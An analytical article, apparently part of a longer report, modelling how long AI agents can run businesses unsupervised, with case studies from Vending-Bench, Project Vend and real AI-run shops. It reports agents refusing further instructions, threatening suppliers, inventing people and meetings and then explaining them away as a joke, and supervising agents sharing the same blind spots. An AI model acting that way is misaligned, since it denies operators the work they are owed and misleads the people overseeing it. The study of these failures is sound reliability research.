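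An error counts as caught only if it is both noticed and repaired. *Wink* (2026) tests a system that steps in when it detects a coding agent misbehaving. After a single intervention, 91% of agents did not repeat the misbehaviour, and in runs with several interventions the rate was 79%. These rates cover only misbehaviour that the system detected, and a run can avoid repeating a mistake and still fail. If a reviewer noticed 60% of errors and agents repaired 91% of those, the catch rate would be 55%. If the noticing and repair rates were equal, each would have to be about 98% to reach a catch rate of 96.2%.

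Review works better when the reviewer has information that the agent lacked or ignored. In the 95 failed runs, the annotator judged that an independent reviewer could have caught 74% of the errors by reading evidence the agent had not used, more than any other check. A shop's reviewer should compare the agent's accounts with the bank statement and the stock list with the shelves. A reviewer that reads only the agent's notes will probably accept the mistakes in them.

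### Scheduled human review

A person can recognise errors that a program misses, but only if the review comes soon enough. If errors again become irreparable after 30 days on average, at a constant rate, a reviewer who finds and fixes every remaining error once a week would catch 89% of them in time, giving the 40-hour agent a 74% chance of getting through the month. Reviewing every second day would catch 97% and raise the chance to 91%.

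Real reviewers miss some errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An owner therefore can't use an agent's success rate alone to work out how much review it will need.

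If checking takes a fifth as long as a person would take to do the work, a manager's 160-hour month needs 32 hours of review. That may still be worthwhile, but the agent then has a part-time supervisor. An estimate of how long it can run the shop unsupervised should count only the repairs made by the agent or by other programs.

### Handing work to fresh agents

Splitting work among several agents makes checks easier, but forum posts on the economics of agents in February 2026 objected that every fresh agent starts again at the high initial failure rate, while an agent that has survived the early hours has a lower one. Under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. If ten fresh agents each take 16 hours of the plan, each has a 69% chance of succeeding, and the chance that all ten succeed is 2.6%. One agent that tries the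 whole plan ten times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

This depends on the failure rate falling within a run, which Zhao's analysis of repeated runs did not detect. If the rate is instead constant within each plan, and κ is below 1 only because some plans are harder than others, then the ten parts of a plan are equally hard. The chance that all ten agents succeed is then 16%, the same as for one agent carrying out the whole plan. If the rate rises within a run, ten fresh agents do better than one agent.

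The comparison also assumes that someone checks the single agent's work but not the team's. Ten tries at the whole plan are useful only if someone can tell which try succeeded. If the same check follows each 16-hour part, and a fresh agent repeats any part that fails, the team needs on average about 14.4 attempts, or 230 hours of work, to finish the plan. One agent repeating the whole plan until it succeeds needs about 1,000 hours. This holds even with the falling failure rate that the objection assumes. Elsewhere, the posts also calculate that dividing a long task into short, checked pieces can cut its cost.

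A shop owner can check the cash, stock and open orders at the end of each week, before errors carry over into the next, but can't repeat a month of trading ten times and keep the best one. If the failure rate doesn't rise within a run, the owner can keep the same agent, avoiding a handover, and still benefit from the weekly check.

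## Allowing for rare breakdowns in which errors bunch together

An agent that averages four serious errors a month could be far from ready to run unsupervised, or almost ready. If the errors occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of a month without one is exp(−4), or about 2%. If the agent instead makes 40 errors in one month out of ten and none in the others, 90% of its months have no serious errors. An owner therefore can't work out the chance of a month without serious errors from the average error rate alone.

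An owner who counts errors in a log and puts the average into the exponential formula assumes that the errors are independent. Time horizons avoid this mistake, because METR counts a failed run as one failure, whether the agent made one error in it or 40. But a horizon doesn't show whether an agent's errors bunch together, which matters once somebody repairs them.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Forty errors in one month out of ten |
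|---|---|---|
| One month with no serious error | 2% | 90% |
| Three months with no serious error | 1 in 163,000 | 73% |
| Surviving a month if 98% of errors get a timely repair | 92% | 94% |
| The same, if repairs fail completely in the bad month | 92% | 90% |

If any serious error is fatal, bunching helps, as it did on the chains of steps. It still helps a little if every error has the same 98% chance of being repaired in time. But bunching hurts if repairs fail in the bad month, which is likely, because an owner with time to fix one error a week can't fix ten.

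### A model with two states

A simple model puts the agent in one of two states, normal work or breakdown. In normal work, it makes potentially fatal errors at a low rate, and it or some check repairs most of them. In each hour of normal work, the agent also has a small constant chance, a, of entering a breakdown, in which it makes many linked errors. In each hour of a breakdown, it has a chance, b, of returning to normal work. Statisticians call this a Markov-modulated Poisson process and can estimate its rates from a dated log of errors.

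If b is zero, the agent never recovers by itself, so every breakdown ends in ruin or a human rescue, and both count as fatal failures. To get through t hours, the agent has to avoid breakdowns, which has probability exp(−at), and also avoid unrepaired errors in normal work, which has probability exp(−ft), where f is the rate of such errors. The chance of doing both is

S(t) = exp(−(a + f)t).

This is the constant-hazard model again, with the rate of entering a breakdown, a, added to the ordinary failure rate, f. Checks that work only in normal times lower f but not a, so they can't raise the probability of surviving to time t above exp(−at).

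Suppose one in 20 of the 40-hour agent's would-be fatal errors starts a breakdown. There would then be one breakdown per 1,154 human-hours, or about seven months of a full-time manager's work. Even if checks caught every other error, the agent would have an 87% chance of lasting one month and a 66% chance of lasting three. An owner who measured a 99% catch rate during a month without a breakdown, and applied it to all errors, would expect chances of 97% and 92%, but the true chances would be 85% and 61%.

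If the agent sometimes recovers, a breakdown is fatal only when the agent causes irreparable damage first. Let d be the chance per hour of such damage during a breakdown. The share of breakdowns that are fatal is d/(b + d), and the overall failure rate is close to f + a·d/(b + d), provided breakdowns are short compared with the time between them. If recovery takes eight hours on average and irreparable damage takes 24, a quarter of breakdowns are fatal, and the 85% becomes 94%. A cap on daily spending lowers d, so it can help even when every check on individual decisions has failed.

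### How simulated businesses derailed

The best-known breakdowns come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which nine language models each ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The models emailed suppliers, set prices and told a helper program when to restock. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its net worth grew in only three of its five runs. Its sales stopped after 102 days on average, compared with averages of 8 to 86 days for the other models.

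In the failed runs, errors came in long unbroken stretches, usually after the same small mistake. The agent sent its helper to restock on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, and the helper reported an error because the goods hadn't arrived yet. A person would have tried again later, but in its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime and refused further instructions. One run of OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed a supplier every day with legal threats, whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

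These models occasionally recovered, so b was small but above zero. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date of a delivery email, restocked and made some sales.

The timing of the failures fits a risk per event better than a risk per hour. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days, when the first deliveries were due, without making a sale. All of this happened early in terms of human working time, since the person who tried the task covered 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, Sonnet's 102 days correspond to less than eight hours of human work.

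Backlund and Petersson also asked whether agents derailed because their memory had filled up. Each model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits alone didn't explain the failures. The correlation is that low largely because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory would have filled. Among the other eight models, it is 0.81. Even 0.81 wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, because a model that gets through more simulated days per message will reach both points later. Better evidence for their conclusion is that Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, and that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

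Simulations have grown since. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and five other benchmarks put agents in charge of online shops or a supermarket. In one of them, *MerchantBench*, decisions take varying amounts of time to produce results, so an agent can make several bad decisions in a row before the first consequence appears. Most of these benchmarks score the money an agent ends up with, and *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents fail. They also reveal little about when, since a shop that loses $300 over a year may have lost it steadily or in one bad week.

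### Project Vend

Anthropic moved the experiment to real customers in *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Most of the agent's errors were ordinary. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack that costs $15 online.

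On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected, and the agent tried to email Anthropic's security staff several times. It then noticed that it was 1 April, wrote notes on a meeting with security that never took place, explained everything as an April Fool's joke and went back to work.

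In terms of the two-state model, the agent entered a breakdown and left it within about a day. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or what ended it. A single breakdown in a month is very weak evidence for the entry rate. With 95% confidence, the true average could be anywhere from one every five days to one every 40 months. The shop's steepest loss came from a different event, a large purchase of metal cubes that the agent then sold for less than it had paid.

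The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent got better tools, and a second agent supervised it as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and suspects that the supervisor may have been a hindrance. After the supervisor arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

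The supervisor also broke down alongside the agent it supervised. Anthropic's staff sometimes came in to find that the two had been messaging each other all night, in one case about "eternal transcendence". Another time, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes these shared blind spots to the two agents running on the same model. Such a supervisor adds little to the catch rate in normal work and may add nothing in a breakdown. Firmer instructions eventually ended the all-night conversations, but people still had to help the agents out of awkward situations with customers.

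### Office vending machines and the trigger for a breakdown

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven vending machines in company offices, run by agents on six models. At least one was probably a Project Vend machine, because an agent in the report used the same business name. The machines had more than $14,000 in sales, but none made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

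One bunch of errors followed from a single decision. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It then agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and gave a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000. After someone questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. These errors were easy to prevent, because a program that compared each price with the cost would have blocked every one of the sales.

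Another breakdown began when Andon Labs staff, who handled refunds by hand, were unresponsive for a while as customers asked for their money. The supervising agent filled its notes with announcements of an "apocalypse" and created many meaningless tasks. Andon Labs reports that this kind of language seems to escalate over time as agents read their own and each other's messages, and that in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently.

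If escalation builds up, breakdowns become more likely the longer the agent runs, and the two-state model's constant entry rate a is too low for later months. The possibility that unanswered messages trigger breakdowns is more worrying for an owner who plans to leave, because a trial with attentive staff would then understate how often breakdowns happen when nobody is there.

### The shops of 2026

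In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes the agent's most serious reported lapse. The agent wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months the agent responded with warnings and extra training. In August the lab told the agent to search its memory for its own rules, and it then recommended firing the employee. If every rescue counts as a fatal failure, this run failed within about four months.

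The shop's other errors were also slow and repetitive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which the agent repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. It also quotes SFGATE, whose reporter found that the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 after five months. At that pace the remaining money would last another seven or eight months, though some of the early spending presumably went to fitting out the shop.

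Andon Labs has limited the damage a breakdown could do. It employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so the agent can't leave them without wages (Fortune, 2026).

An agent that runs on Google's Gemini and has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026 went wrong sooner. In its first week of ordering, it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones in sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and that on some days it ordered too much bread or none in time. A barista told the news agency AFP that the agent messaged him at night and forgot his holiday requests (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*).

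Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the ordering errors on the model's limited memory, since the agent forgets past orders that no longer fit in it. This doesn't contradict *Vending-Bench*, which tested whether the agent collapses completely when its memory fills up. Forgetting makes the agent keep repeating the same mistake while the rest of the business keeps running. Wang and colleagues likewise found that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer.

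The café's finances were weak from the start. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that it had sold $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left of more than $21,000, although much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A business can fail this way without a breakdown or even an identifiable error.

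| Run | Model | Length | Human help | First serious failure reported | Did errors bunch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, best model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 2,000 messages | None | Within 18 simulated days in the worst run | Yes, usually to the end of the run |
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | Restocking, objections from customers | Identity episode, 31 March 2025; other errors undated | Yes, for about a day |
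| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Months | Restocking, approving purchases, rescues | Undated | Yes, on some nights |
| Office vending machines | Six models | Months in at least one case | Approving purchases, refunds, reminders | Undated | Yes, in two reported cases |
| San Francisco shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Since April 2026 | Clerks, lab reviews of decisions | Forgotten attendance policy, by August | No, slow and repeated errors |
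| Stockholm café | Google Gemini | Since April 2026 | Baristas, lab ready to step in | Ordering errors, first week | Repeated errors, no reported breakdown |

### When many copies fail together

An owner with one shop cares about the chance that this shop breaks down. A landlord, insurer or supplier who deals with many such shops also cares whether they break down at the same time. Suppose 100 shops use the same agent, and each has a 10% chance of a breakdown in any month. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten shops break down each month, and more than 20 do so in less than one month in 1,000. If all the breakdowns share a common cause, each shop's risk is still 10%, but all 100 shops break down together in one month out of ten on average.

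There is good reason to expect errors to have common causes. Anthropic warned after the first phase of Project Vend that agents based on similar models tend to go wrong for similar reasons, and its own supervisor agent was later an example. Using a different developer's model may not help much, because the models in *Vending-Bench* came from three developers and most often failed by misreading the same kind of delivery email.

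Faults can also start outside the model. Willison (2026) recalls an Anthropic report on bugs that affected only the copies of its models running on TPUs, a type of AI chip. An owner whose agent ran on those chips would have had a worse agent for a while without changing anything. A developer's model update can also make the agent worse in every shop that uses it on the same day, and an owner's clean record up to then applies only to the old model. Shared software can spread faults too. In September 2026 Andon Labs released a research preview of Pion, a platform on which other people can hand businesses over to its agents, and a flaw in Pion could affect all of those businesses.

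Trials that use many copies are less informative when failures share a common cause. Earlier, 114 copies that each ran a shop for one week without failure counted as 28 months of work. Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad update, strikes every copy about once in six months. It has a 4% chance of striking during the test week, so the trial would almost certainly miss it. A single shop that traded for 28 months would have four or five such faults.

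When outcomes are correlated, statisticians convert the number of copies, n, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies. With ρ = 0.1, the 114 copies are worth about nine. Owners can lower the correlation by starting trials in different weeks and by moving a few shops to a new model before the rest. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for businesses that agents run.

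### Checking a log for bunching

The first check compares the variance of weekly error counts with their mean. The two are about equal if errors are independent and the rate is steady. For example, suppose two agents each make 12 errors in 12 weeks. One has weekly counts of 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, with a variance 0.9 times the mean. The other has counts of 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a variance 6.7 times the mean. With independent errors at a steady rate, the ratio would be above 1.8 in only about one 12-week record in 20.

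A high ratio doesn't prove that the agent broke down. There can be more errors in Christmas week because there is more work, so the owner should compare errors per human-hour. Nine errors in a week may also come from a single wrong price that nine customers paid, so the log has to show whether each error is new or follows from an earlier one.

The gaps between errors offer another way to check for bunching, one that doesn't depend on where one week ends and the next begins. If errors are independent, half the gaps are shorter than 69% of the average gap, and only one in 20 is more than three times the average. Bunching produces many very short gaps and a few very long ones. In the second agent's log, eight of the 11 gaps fall inside a single week. If an owner finds bunches, the correct input to the survival formula is the number of bunches rather than the number of errors.

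Neither check can reveal a breakdown that hasn't happened yet. If an agent has a 10% chance of a breakdown each month, a three-month trial has a 73% chance of including none, in which case the error counts will look independent. With one breakdown per 1,154 human-hours, as in the earlier example, an owner would need about 3,460 hours, or 22 months of a manager's work, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

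### How little the published records allow

No published record of a real business run by an agent is detailed enough for either check. The accounts describe incidents, some with dates, but none lists every error with the time it happened or gives the total hours worked. Without the hours, three or four reported breakdowns can't be turned into a rate. The accounts are also a skewed sample, since journalists and companies are more likely to write up strange behavior, such as an agent claiming to own a blazer, than a week of correct orders.

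The San Francisco agent responded publicly to a request for logs that would separate its decisions from those of humans. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, reports dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, but gives examples instead of a log. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues recorded the step at which each failed run of their marshmallow game ended.

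The real shops are also too few and too alike to represent agents in general. Andon Labs was involved in all of them, and most ran on versions of Claude. Customers of the office machines often tried to trick the agent, which would happen less in an ordinary shop. In the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock. But in every case people were available to approve purchases, answer questions or stop a bad contract, and no published run shows how an agent's errors bunch without such help.
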